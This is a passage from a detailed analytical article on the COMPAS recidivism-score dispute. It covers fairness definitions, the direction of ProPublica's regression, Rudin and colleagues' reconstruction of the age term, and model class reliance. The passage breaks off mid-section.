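The mathematics does not determine which condition to give up. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that a score of 7 should mean the same for everyone. They said that giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants to even out the error rates would violate equal treatment. But they did not dismiss ProPublica's findings. Because the errors fall more heavily on Black defendants, the four researchers saw a duty to look for other policies, such as replacing money bail with electronic monitoring.

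The argument for comparing error rates is based on their consequences for defendants. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives people labelled higher-risk a longer penalty. Under it, the average extra penalty for Black defendants who do not reoffend, compared with white defendants who do not, is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label meant 30 more days in jail, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County would serve an average of 6.4 days more than white non-reoffenders. Black reoffenders would also serve about 6 days more than white reoffenders, because the label misses fewer of them. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. Among people who did not reoffend, adjusting for age in years, sex, prior offences and type of charge lowers the odds ratio for receiving the higher-risk label, comparing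 Black with white defendants, from 2.6 to 1.72.

Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who had co-written a proposal to equalise error rates, told ProPublica that without equal rates one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the prediction. In the legal literature, Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring algorithmic fairness* that equal predictive accuracy concerns what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the official does. Hellman instead gives weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's table that ratio is 1.5 for Black defendants (805 to 532) and 0.8 for white defendants (349 to 461).

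Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In one of his examples, a teacher marks two classes by the same rubric, and 80% of the B grades given in each class are deserved. The first class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has 10 and 20. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the first class (10%) and 4 of the 10 in the second (40%). Long thinks that students in the second class still can't complain of unfairness between the classes, since the teacher applied one standard equally reliably to both. He adds that equal false positive rates would require different cut-offs for different groups whatever the label was for. If a high score brought a cash payment instead of detention, Black defendants would need a higher score to get it.

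Long's argument is a good reason not to treat unequal false positive rates as proof that a score is biased. It does not show that the resulting burden is acceptable, and he does not conclude that the use of COMPAS is fair. He accepts that if detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, that difference in harm could justify different cut-offs, whatever the base rates.

Both measures also rely on arrests and charges as a record of offending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more often than white offenders, part of the gap in base rates comes from that difference in detection. A score with equal predictive values for arrest would then overstate Black defendants' risk of offending relative to white defendants', and Northpointe's defence would fail by its own standard.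 The false positive rates would also be unreliable, because some people counted as non-reoffenders did reoffend.

Other scholars would set both measures aside. Huq (2019), a law professor, proposes judging criminal justice algorithms by their long-term effects on racial stratification. Kasy (2024) objects in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, and calls for research on how automated decisions change people's welfare. Either approach would need evidence of how judges used the scores and what happened to defendants as a result, which ProPublica's error tables do not contain.

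None of these disagreements depends on the secret formula. If Northpointe had published every weight in July 2016, the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants would have been labeled higher-risk without reoffending, and each side would have calculated its rates from those counts as before. Corbett-Davies and colleagues complained that Northpointe's secrecy made a full assessment of fairness impossible, and for other questions they were right. The formula could show, for instance, whether the company had left out information that would have distinguished lower-risk Black defendants from higher-risk ones, a fault that equal predictive values can hide. But a court could not use the formula to decide whether to care more about what a label means or about who bears the errors. Broward County officials said in late 2016 that neither ProPublica's findings nor the research that followed had led them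 to change how they used the scores.

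## July 2016: how the direction of the regression changed the verdict

Northpointe's other main objection was to the direction of the regression behind the "45 percent" finding. Tests of a risk score normally predict the outcome from the score. ProPublica predicted the score from the outcome, and Northpointe said this regression was misspecified. Flores and colleagues called it a "statistical oddity" and suspected that the reporters had confused their independent and dependent variables.

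The order of events is a poor reason to reject the model, because a regression can describe which people got high scores without implying that later offences caused those scores. The direction matters because ProPublica had also run a regression in the usual direction, predicting later offences from scores, and its race coefficient seemed to indicate the opposite bias.

### ProPublica's survival model

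A survival model predicts how soon an event happens, here a new offence. It uses the hazard, the rate at which people who have not yet reoffended do so at a given moment. A hazard ratio of 2 means one group reoffends at twice the rate of another. ProPublica used a Cox proportional hazards model, as Northpointe had in its own validation study. This model assumes that the hazard ratio between two groups stays constant over time, but it allows the underlying rate to vary freely.

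ProPublica counted people as at risk from the day of their assessment until they committed a new offence or the court records ended, excluding time spent in jail or prison. Because the model accounts for time, ProPublica could include people with less than two years of follow-up, which raised the sample to 10,314.

In ProPublica's analysis with the risk category as the only predictor, people with a high score reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with a low score. Northpointe's study had found a ratio of 5.6. ProPublica described its figure as "3.5 times as likely", but the figure compares rates, not probabilities. In Flores and colleagues' tables, 75% of people with a high score and 32% of people with a low score were rearrested within two years, a ratio of 2.3.

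ProPublica then added race to the model and let the effect of each category differ by race. Without the terms for other racial groups, the result was:

> log hazard = baseline + 0.279 × (Black) + 0.843 × (medium) + 1.284 × (high) − 0.173 × (Black and medium) − 0.190 × (Black and high)

The baseline is the log hazard of a white defendant with a low score. Raising *e* to the power of the other terms gives each group's hazard relative to that defendant's:

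| Risk category | White defendants | Black defendants | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

In every category, Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate than white defendants. This suggests that the scores were too low for Black defendants, whereas the coefficient of 0.477 in the reverse regression suggested that they were too high. The evidence is strongest in the low category. Based on a rough calculation from the published standard errors, chance could explain the gaps of 11% and 9% in the other two.

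ProPublica drew a different conclusion from the same six numbers by comparing risk categories within each race. High-risk white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-risk white defendants, while for Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. ProPublica inferred that the score performed differently for the two races, although the statistical evidence was weak. The ratio is smaller for Black defendants mainly because low-risk Black defendants reoffended more often than low-risk white defendants. That is a reason to doubt the low label, but it doesn't show that Black defendants' scores were too high. For the violent score, ProPublica found no significant difference of this kind.

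### How a neutral score can fail in both directions

A score that ignores race can produce both positive coefficients, even though they look contradictory. Suppose everyone has an underlying risk that nobody can observe. It averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, with a variance of 1 within each group. The score equals a person's risk plus random noise. The outcome, a measure of how much the person later offends, equals the same risk plus separate random noise. Both kinds of noise have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and neither depends on the group.

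Two people, one from each group, both score 1. Within each group, half of the variation in scores comes from real differences in risk and half from noise, so on average only half of a person's distance from the group average is real. The person from group A scored 1 point above the group's average, so the best estimate of that person's risk is 0.5. The person from group B scored exactly the group's average, so the best estimate is 1. Since the noise in the outcome averages zero, these estimates are also the best predictions of the two outcomes.

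The same reasoning works backwards from the outcome, because the outcome is just as noisy as the score:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome of people who scored 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average score of people whose outcome was 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The two regressions are therefore:

> outcome = 0.5 × score + 0.5 × (group B)
>
> score = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × (group B)

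The score treats people from both groups in exactly the same way, but an analyst who ran only the first regression would say that it understates group B's risk, and one who ran only the second would say that it overstates that risk.

The size of each coefficient depends on a different source of noise. Let *d* be the difference in average risk between the groups, *s* the variance of the noise in the score and *t* the variance of the noise in the outcome. With the variance of risk still at 1:

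> group coefficient when predicting the outcome = d × s / (1 + s)
>
> group coefficient when predicting the score = d × t / (1 + t)

If the score measured risk perfectly, *s* would be zero, and so would the group coefficient in the regression that predicts the outcome. In the reverse regression, the group coefficient would still be 0.5. Even a perfect measure of risk would therefore fail ProPublica's test, because a person's later record depends partly on luck.

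This weakens ProPublica's answer to Northpointe's charge that it had ignored the difference in base rates. ProPublica replied that its logistic regression had adjusted for later reoffending. In the example, the groups' average scores differ by 1 point, and adjusting for the outcome removes only half of that. ProPublica's other controls, such as age and prior offences, would remove more. But any difference in risk that remained between Black and white defendants after those controls would still raise the race coefficient.

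The example also shows what happens when a score really does treat the groups differently. Suppose that the designer adds a fixed number of points to the score of everyone in group B:

| Points added for group B | Group coefficient, predicting the score | Group coefficient, predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Both coefficients are positive for any adjustment between −0.5 and 1, so finding two positive coefficients, as ProPublica did, is compatible with a penalty for group B, no adjustment, or a discount. The designer would have to subtract half a point from everyone in group B to pass the reverse test, but add a full point to pass the other test. This is the conflict that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved, expressed as a regression. A zero coefficient when predicting the outcome corresponds to calibration,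 and a zero coefficient when predicting the score corresponds to balance among people with the same outcome.

### The same puzzle in studies of pay

Economists had run into this problem decades earlier, in studies of whether employers underpaid women and Black workers. The usual method was to predict pay from qualifications and sex or race. Around 1980, several researchers proposed reversing this and asking whether men were less qualified than women on the same pay. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) collected cases in which the two methods disagreed, although one would expect that if men earn more than equally qualified women, they are also less qualified than equally paid women.

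At the University of Illinois, for example, male academics earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. But women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men on the same salary, which suggests the opposite. At a Chicago bank, the usual method showed men overpaid by about 16%, and the reverse method by about 3%. As Goldberger noted, the reverse method was obviously attractive to employers defending discrimination suits, and some had already used it in court.

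The two-group example is a special case of a model that Goldberger analysed, with the amount of discrimination set to zero. Goldberger's broader point was that neither direction is correct in general. The right choice depends on how the measured variables relate to whatever the employer is rewarding:

- **The qualifications feed into the employer's judgement.** The employer may also know things that the researcher does not. If those are unrelated to sex among people with the same measured qualifications, predicting pay gives the right answer, and the reverse method understates discrimination.
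- **The qualifications are only noisy signs of productivity.** If the employer observes productivity exactly and, apart from any discrimination, pays exactly according to it, the reverse method gives the right answer. Predicting pay then overstates discrimination.
- **The qualifications are noisy signs and pay is noisy too.** Predicting pay then overstates discrimination and the reverse method understates it.

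ProPublica's regression mixed variables of different kinds. Age and criminal history feed into the score, so they resemble the qualifications in the first case. Later reoffending is a noisy sign of risk, as in the other two cases. Calling the regression "reverse" was also a weaker criticism than Northpointe implied. Because it predicts a score that an institution gave a person, it resembles the economists' usual method. It is reversed only by the conventions of test validation, in which the score is the predictor.

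Goldberger also proposed a check. If several qualifications are all noisy signs of the same productivity, running the reverse method on each one separately should give the same estimate of discrimination. In a national sample of 4,542 people, the estimates for men and women disagreed far more than chance would allow. The test statistic was 172, and chance alone would produce a value above 6 only about one time in 20. The Chicago bank's data passed the same test. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, applied the approach to faculty salaries at a large university and got 11 estimates that were statistically inconsistent with one another. ProPublica's regression contained only one later outcome, so there was no second estimate to compare.

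### What ProPublica replied

ProPublica answered that it was testing whether race was related to getting a high score after accounting for age, sex and criminal history, not trying to predict who would reoffend. It said it had found a racial gap before adding later reoffending to the model, and that the gap remained afterwards. If so, the finding did not depend on the variable that Flores and colleagues thought was out of sequence. But removing that variable doesn't solve the problem in the example, where the group coefficient without any adjustment for the outcome is 1, the whole difference in risk.

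Each regression matches one side of the dispute over error rates. Predicting the outcome from the score tests what a score means to a judge. Only the reverse regression, which predicts the score, compares the scores of defendants who later behaved alike. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made this distinction in ProPublica's reply for general readers, saying that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from the defendant's.

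Later work suggests that the two kinds of test are more useful together. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) studied two common checks on decisions such as lending. A benchmark test compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, and an outcome test compares how those decisions turn out. For instance, if lenders approve Black applicants less often and those they approve repay more often, they may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. Either test can indicate discrimination where none exists. But Gaebler and Goel proved that at least one of them must be right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. Under that condition, when both tests give the same result, that result is correct.

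The two tests conflict when applied to the higher-risk label. Black defendants received the label more often than white defendants, which suggests that COMPAS held them to a harsher standard. But Black defendants who received it reoffended slightly more often than white defendants who did, which suggests that COMPAS held white defendants to the harsher standard. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether COMPAS treated either race more harshly. Gaebler and Goel found that their assumption held approximately in COMPAS data, but they measured risk with the COMPAS scores themselves, so their check is of limited help in a dispute about those scores.

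The regressions do agree about sex. In ProPublica's reverse regression, women were more likely than otherwise similar men to get a higher general score, with a coefficient of 0.221. Women also reoffended less often than men with the same score. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, and Flores and colleagues found that women's odds of rearrest were 0.61 times those of men of the same score, age and race. The general score probably overstated women's risk relative to men's. Noise in a neutral score cannot easily explain both results, because in the example the group with the lower average risk has a negative coefficient in both regressions, whereas women had a positive one when ProPublica predicted the score. Northpointe sold a version of the test designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

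ProPublica replied that, once it had corrected for age, sex and prior offences, Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. If so, both regressions would indicate that scores were too high for Black defendants, and noise alone would no longer be an adequate explanation. But the reply gave no coefficients, and the published survival model, which has no such controls, shows the opposite. The closest published test is a regression by Flores and colleagues, which found no significant racial difference at a given score. It did not control for prior offences, so it doesn't refute ProPublica's claim.

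Neither direction of the regression can distinguish a biased score from a real difference in risk that the data measure poorly. Publishing the formula would not have been enough either. In the two-group example, the formula is fully known and ignores the group, yet both coefficients are still 0.5. The analyst still lacks each person's underlying risk, which neither Northpointe nor ProPublica could observe.

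## 2018 to 2020: how the treatment of age changed the finding on race

The 2016 arguments over ProPublica's regression were about its direction. In 2018 Rudin and two colleagues at Duke University objected instead to how it handled age. They used public records to work out how the COMPAS formula treats a defendant's age, and found a curve where Northpointe's manual gives a linear equation. They concluded that ProPublica's finding on race rested on a wrong assumption about age. Their evidence for the curve is good, but their evidence that it explains the race coefficient is much weaker, and some figures in their article are evidence against that explanation.

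### Finding the age term without the formula

The manual's equation for the violent score has a consequence that an outsider can check without knowing any of the weights. Consider people whose current arrest is their first, so that their age at first arrest equals their current age. Suppose that they also have the lowest possible value on every subscale. For them the two age terms merge, and the equation shrinks to:

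> lowest violent score at a given age = −(w₁ + w₂) × age + a constant

Here w₁ is the weight on current age and w₂ the weight on age at first arrest. Anyone else of the same age must score higher, because an earlier first arrest and every subscale raise the score. In a plot of raw scores against age, these people form the lower edge of the points, and that edge should be a straight line.

In Broward County it bends. For both scores, the edge falls steeply among the youngest defendants and flattens out with age. To read this edge as the formula's age term, Rudin and colleagues needed four assumptions:

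1. For most ages, the file contains at least one person whose first arrest came at their current age and who has the lowest possible value on every subscale.
2. Each input adds its own separate amount to the raw score, whatever the values of the other inputs.
3. Only the two ages can lower the score.
4. At any given age, the lowest score belongs to someone with the latest possible first arrest and nothing added by the subscales.

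They then fitted the curve in two stages. First they fitted a polynomial to the lower edge and dropped anyone more than 0.05 points below it, because they suspected the file had the person's age wrong. This removed fewer than ten people for each score. Next they fitted a linear spline, a chain of straight pieces joined end to end, to the people on the edge with no known record (100 for the general score and 92 for the violent score).

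| Score | Ages | Age term in raw points |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
| General | 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |
| Violent | Up to 21.77 | −0.205 × age + 1.815 |
| Violent | 21.77 to 34.51 | −0.070 × age − 1.114 |
| Violent | 34.51 to 47.91 | −0.040 × age − 2.151 |
| Violent | 47.91 and over | −0.026 × age − 2.865 |

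Each additional year of age lowers the general score by 0.056 points for someone in their twenties and by 0.021 points for someone over 50. Age alone puts an 18-year-old about 1.1 points above a 41-year-old, the ages of Brisha Borden and Vernon Prater, whose cases opened ProPublica's story.

The violence score is harsher on the very young. Between the ages of 18 and 22, the age term falls by 0.78 points, almost as much as over the next twelve years. This spline gives an 18-year-old with a clean record and the lowest value on every subscale a raw score of about −1.9. In Northpointe's composite norm group, anything above −2.0 counts as at least medium risk. If Broward County used that group, an 18-year-old could get the higher-risk label for violence on age alone.

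### How firm the curve is

At many ages, several people share exactly the same lowest score, up to seven of them on the violent scale. This is what one would expect if they all had the minimum on every other input, because a program gives the same output for the same inputs. Rudin and colleagues also checked whether the edge bends only because the file has more young people, since a larger group tends to contain more extreme values. They redrew the edge with at most 150 people of each age and got nearly the same curve.

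Northpointe's reply gave the curve some support. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company as calling the printed equation "informal" and saying that a discussion of "variable transformations" was beyond the manual's scope. Transforming age is the obvious way to produce such a curve.

The exact shape is less certain because it depends on the assumptions. Nobody outside the company could see the answers to the twelve items on work and schooling. The items include whether the person finished high school, has a job and has a trade, and an 18-year-old will seldom have all three. If no 18-year-old in the file has the lowest possible value on these items, the edge is too high at that age, and part of the steep early drop reflects schooling and work. Several 18-year-olds share the lowest score, but that doesn't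 rule this out, because they could easily all lack the same thing.

The edge also combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because everyone who defines it was first arrested at their current age. Rudin and colleagues treat it as the effect of current age only, so for a 40-year-old first arrested at 18, subtracting the edge removes a discount for a late first arrest that this person never had. They looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and could not find one, although the manual lists that age as an input.

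The assumption that inputs add up separately is the hardest to reconcile with what Northpointe has published. Its July 2016 critique lists an "arrest rate" among the inputs. Such a rate is normally the number of arrests divided by a number of years, which would combine age and criminal record. Rudin and colleagues inferred instead that if age enters additively, the formula uses no such rate. To check, they subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without age as a predictor. The accuracy hardly changed. But both versions included age at first arrest, as Northpointe pointed out, and that variable can partly substitute for current age.

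An arrest rate might by itself make the relation between age and score curve, depending on how the company defines the rate. If the current arrest counts, one arrest divided by the years since, say, a person's sixteenth birthday falls quickly at first and slowly later, much as the fitted curves do. Whether or not the rate has this effect, a single straight line or a few flat steps would describe the relation between age and score badly.

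### Three bins, not a straight line

In the 2018 preprint of their critique, Rudin and colleagues incorrectly wrote that ProPublica's analysis "assumed linearity in age". The 2020 version correctly describes the analysis as using "three broad predefined age bins".

The correction changes the objection, because a regression with age bins ignores all age differences within a bin, while a straight line would miss only the curve in the effect of age. Under the general spline, the age term falls by almost 0.9 points between ages 25 and 45. ProPublica's regression puts that whole range, which includes more than half of its sample, in a single bin, so it allows no effect of age there.

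Bins can create a race gap when the groups differ in age within them. In Broward County they probably did, because the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The following is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that the formula consists of the age spline and nothing else, and compare a Black defendant of 31 with a white defendant of 34:

> age term at 31 = −0.056 × 31 − 0.181 = −1.917
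>
> age term at 34 = −0.033 × 34 − 0.961 = −2.083

The younger man scores about 0.17 points higher, or 0.15 without the small jump that rounding leaves where the two pieces meet. The formula does not include race. But a regression with age bins puts both men in the same category, so it cannot attribute the difference to age. If three years were the typical age difference inside the bin, the regression would attribute the 0.17 points to race.

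The three-year gap is an assumption. The six-year gap between the medians overstates the problem, because part of it is a difference between age bins, which ProPublica's regression adjusts for.

A result from Chouldechova helps convert years of age into log odds, the units of ProPublica's regression. In a model of who got the higher-risk label among people who did not reoffend, each year of age lowered the log odds by 0.079. By that estimate, a three-year age difference changes the log odds by 0.24, about half of ProPublica's race coefficient of 0.477. The objection is serious because a modest age difference inside the bins could account for a large part of the finding.

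### The missing rerun

The natural test is to rerun ProPublica's regression with a better age term and see whether the race coefficient changes. The public file gives exact ages, but nobody appears to have published a version with a spline or any other flexible treatment of age.

Rudin and colleagues reran ProPublica's regression on their own processed version of the data, which had 5,759 records instead of 6,172, but kept the same three age bins. The race coefficient was 0.521, slightly above ProPublica's. They presented the result as a replication of a flawed model and warned that its significance levels were invalid because the model handled age wrongly. Although they had the age spline by then, their article doesn't include a version of the regression that uses it.

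The closest published substitute is Chouldechova's model, which uses much the same controls as ProPublica's but includes age as a linear term in years. Its odds ratio for race is 1.72, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.547, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.72.

A straight line also fits age imperfectly, but it removes most of the error that bins cause. Between 27 and 33, the general spline falls by 0.34 points. A straight line drawn through the spline's values at 20 and 50 would fall by 0.26 over the same six years, leaving 0.08 unexplained, while a single bin would leave all 0.34 unexplained. If the bins had produced most of ProPublica's race coefficient, a model that uses age in years should have a much smaller one, but Chouldechova's is no smaller.

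This counts against the strong form of the critique but does not refute it. Chouldechova's sample leaves out everyone who reoffended, so the two coefficients describe different groups of people. A fair comparison would change only the age term. A binned regression restricted to non-reoffenders might have given a figure well above 0.547, in which case binning caused some of the distortion that Rudin and colleagues suspected.

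### A rule that uses only age

ProPublica's case also rested on error rates, and Rudin and colleagues used age to challenge that evidence too. They wrote the simplest rule they could think of, which predicts an arrest within two years if a defendant is 24 or younger and otherwise predicts none. On the Broward County records, the rule's false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. They divided the data at random into ten parts and found the same pattern throughout.

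The rule produces this pattern because Black defendants in the file are younger. More of them fall under the age limit, including more of those who will not reoffend.

The gaps with COMPAS are 22 and 20 points, so the age-only rule reproduces a little under half of the imbalance ProPublica reported. Adding the person's criminal record may be enough to reproduce the rest. Rudin and colleagues, citing earlier work by Angelino and others, report that a very simple model based on age and number of prior offences is "just as unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

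These rules are good evidence for the narrow point that error tables like ProPublica's cannot show whether a formula uses anything connected with race beyond age and criminal record. A rule that uses only age and criminal record can produce similar tables.

Rudin and colleagues also argue that ProPublica, by controlling for age and criminal record in its regression, accepted that a score could fairly depend on both, so error rates that ignore them cannot be evidence of unfairness. This does not follow, because an analyst may control for age to see how much of a gap remains without approving of a rule that detains people for being young. Whatever the cause of the label, 805 Black defendants were labeled higher-risk and did not reoffend.

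"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" argues that people can debate whether the age-only rule is fair because they can see what it does. The paper doesn't claim that the rule is fair. It mentions one possible standard, equal error rates within each age group, but notes that any policy aimed at young people would still fall more heavily on Black defendants.

### What race still predicts once age is gone

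The same article contains a better test of the race finding than ProPublica's regression. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the fitted age curve from each person's raw score and tested whether race helped predict the remainder. This method avoids age bins and uses the full raw score, whereas ProPublica used a yes-or-no label.

They tried four prediction methods: ordinary linear regression and three kinds of machine learning that can fit complicated patterns. Each method used current age, age at first arrest and the criminal-record items that outsiders could compute. They then compared the errors with and without race, using the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical size of a miss in raw points. The percentages in the next table are new calculations from their figures for the general score.

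| Method | Error without race | Error with race | Remaining variance removed by adding race | Remaining variance removed by adding age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 3.8% | 1.9% |

Rudin and colleagues saw little difference between the two columns of errors. They hypothesized that race has little or no bearing on the score once age and past offences are accounted for. They noted that for each model that included race, they had found an almost equally accurate one without it.

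Adding race to the linear model reduces this error only slightly, but the reduction is too large to be an accident of sampling. Variance, the square of the error, falls from 0.328 to 0.316, or by 3.8%. In a regression on 5,000 people, a variable with no real connection to the score would reduce the variance by about 0.02% on average, so the reduction from race is nearly 200 times as large.

The 3.8% reduction is not negligible either. If race entered the model only as Black or not Black, and the two groups were about equal in number, it would correspond to a gap of roughly 0.2 raw points between people of the same age and known record. On the general spline, a gap that size matches an age difference of about four years for someone in their twenties. The gap between Black and white defendants would be smaller if part of the reduction came from differences among Hispanic and other defendants.

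Shares of variance make group differences look small. According to Chouldechova, the average decile scores of Black and white defendants were 0.60 standard deviations apart before any adjustment. With a gap of that size, race accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the two groups' scores, yet 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants got the higher-risk label. After adjustment for age and record, race accounts for 4% of the remaining variance, which is a smaller disparity than the original but not a negligible one.

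The last column of the table gives another comparison. Adding race improves the linear prediction by 3.8%, more than three times the 1.1% improvement from adding age. The two columns start from the same full model, since Rudin and colleagues say in the preprint's notes that race was among the predictors in both versions of the age test. They took the small effect of adding age as a sign that their curve had already removed age from the general score. By the same reasoning, the larger effect of adding race suggests that what remains of the score still depends on race.

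For the violent score, adding race removes between 3% and 6% of the remaining variance, depending on the method. Adding age removes about as much, which suggests that the spline for this score did not capture the whole effect of age. The race figures are therefore harder to interpret.

### What the missing answers could hide

A race gap in the remainder does not show that COMPAS penalises race, because the remainder also contains everything the formula takes from the questionnaire. For the general score, the researchers had none of the 22 items on work, schooling and drugs.

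To account for the missing subscales, Rudin and colleagues used race as a stand-in, reasoning that the two were probably highly correlated. Race improved the predictions only a little, so neither race nor anything closely tied to it seemed to matter much.

But race can stand in only for the part of a subscale that differs between the groups. If answers about work and schooling determined the entire remainder, and the average Black and white defendants were 0.4 standard deviations apart on them, adding race to the model would remove about 4% of the variance, assuming groups of equal size. The researchers found a reduction of that size. Their figures are therefore compatible with a formula in which employment and education count heavily and put Black defendants at a disadvantage.

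The results for criminal record are a reason to be cautious about the method. According to the manual, past offences feed into both scores, yet Rudin and colleagues found only a weak dependence on them. For the general score, they saw no clear lower edge when they plotted the remainder against the number of prior charges, and the record items predicted the remainder poorly. For the violent score, they saw a sharp edge when they plotted the remainder against the history of violence, but that history improved the predictions little. They found no sign that the violent score depended on the history of noncompliance.

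Northpointe replied that its software counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues recounted the record by arrests, grouping all charges with the same date, a somewhat clearer edge emerged for the general score. They thought cleaner data might let them recover how the score depends on criminal history. Their method can nearly miss an input that the company says the score uses, because of how the analyst counted it, so it is poorly suited to showing that the score barely depends on race.

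In the reply, the authors suggest that inputs missing from ProPublica's data could "benevolently explain" why some white and Black defendants with similar records got different scores. They were more wary of these inputs in the original article. There they described some questions, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, as stand-ins for socioeconomic status, and warned that relying heavily on them could lead to a kind of bias that one might want to avoid. If unemployment explains the race gap, ProPublica was wrong about the mechanism, but a defendant who gets a higher score for being out of work may still not consider that explanation benevolent.

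### From shown to not shown

Later analysts have not settled the matter, and some have again sided with ProPublica. Khademi and Honavar (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*, applied a measure from causal statistics to the COMPAS data and reported "strong evidence" of bias against African American defendants. They add that their estimates are robust to unmeasured confounding, meaning factors outside the data that affect the comparison. Tests of this kind usually measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. Here the hidden factors include whole subscales that feed directly into the score, so they could be very strong.

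Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, also conclude that race causes higher COMPAS scores and say that their causal methods overcome the objections to earlier work. The objections they name, that critics of COMPAS neglected base rates and false negatives, do not concern the shape of the age term or the missing questionnaires. They also mistakenly describe ProPublica's file as COMPAS's training data. The file records people scored in 2013 and 2014 with a tool that Northpointe had already built, so comparing it with the scores cannot show how much bias the formula added beyond any in its training data.

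Analysts still group age into categories. *Technical Report* (2026) does so when it applies a method called causal ANOVA to COMPAS, and it finds that the part explained by race grows with age. Wide categories raise the same doubt, because people within each one can still differ in age.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) cites Rudin, Wang and Coker, along with earlier criticisms by Flores and colleagues and by Northpointe, to support its statement that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That wording is more defensible than that of Rudin and colleagues, who call ProPublica's conclusions "invalid" and its analysis "faulty". In their abstract, however, Rudin and colleagues claim only that the scores need not reflect race once age and past offences are accounted for, and they also concede in the article that their hypotheses can be verified only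 by the designers.

ProPublica's claim to have isolated the effect of race is therefore unproven, though it has not been disproved. The missing questionnaire items were enough to leave it unproven in 2016, before anyone had questioned the age bins. The bins are a further reason for doubt, but no one has published the regression that would measure how much they matter.

A weaker claim has held up better, that Black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants of similar age and known record. Chouldechova's model, which includes age in years, supports it, and the errors that Rudin and colleagues published suggest that a gap remains even after subtracting their own age curve. Using a spline for age in ProPublica's regression could still shrink the race coefficient. It could not show whether any remaining gap came from answers about jobs, schooling and drugs, because ProPublica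 never had the questionnaires.

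## 2018 to 2021: rival models of the score and faults in the data

A race coefficient describes one model of the score, and other models may fit the same scores almost as well while giving race a larger role or none. Rudin and colleagues had found such pairs of models when they tested the score with and without race. Other researchers studied the whole set of well-fitting models or tried to build a readable copy of COMPAS. In 2019 an economist found that ProPublica's file wrongly included nearly a thousand people.

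### Many models, one set of scores

The invented town shows how rival models arise. Suppose that a score there averages 6 for people under 25 and 4 for everyone else, and that factors the auditor cannot see add a variance of 6.4. Side of town does not affect the score. An auditor who predicts the score from age has an average squared error of 6.4. An auditor who uses side of town instead predicts 5.6 for Northsiders and 4.4 for Southsiders, because four-fifths of Northsiders are under 25 and four-fifths of Southsiders are not. This auditor's average squared error is 7.04, only 10% higher.

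Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting a range that covers all such models. Their basic measure is model reliance:

> model reliance = average squared error after scrambling a variable / average squared error before

To scramble race, the analyst gives each person the race of someone else chosen at random and changes nothing else. A reliance of 1 means the model does not use race, and a reliance of 2 means its error doubles when race is scrambled. In the town, the model based on age has a reliance of 1 on side of town, and its rival has a reliance of 1.10.

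Model class reliance is the range of this measure across every model that predicts well enough:

1. Choose a family of models and fit one of them as a reference.
2. Keep every model in the family whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than a set amount.
3. Report the smallest and the largest reliance among the models kept.

Fisher and colleagues applied this method to the violent recidivism scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They used a family of models flexible enough to follow curves, fitted the reference model to 500 defendants, and set the tolerance at about 10% of its error. They scrambled race and sex together, then scrambled age, number of prior offences and type of charge together.

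| Variables scrambled | Reference model | Range across accurate models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The two ranges do not overlap, so every accurate model in the family relied more on age and criminal record than on race and sex. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex have at most a "modest" influence on the score and may have none.

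"Modest" may undersell the upper end. For two groups of equal size, with a constant gap between otherwise identical people, a general result in the same article reduces to:

> model reliance = 1 + gap² / (2 × average squared error)

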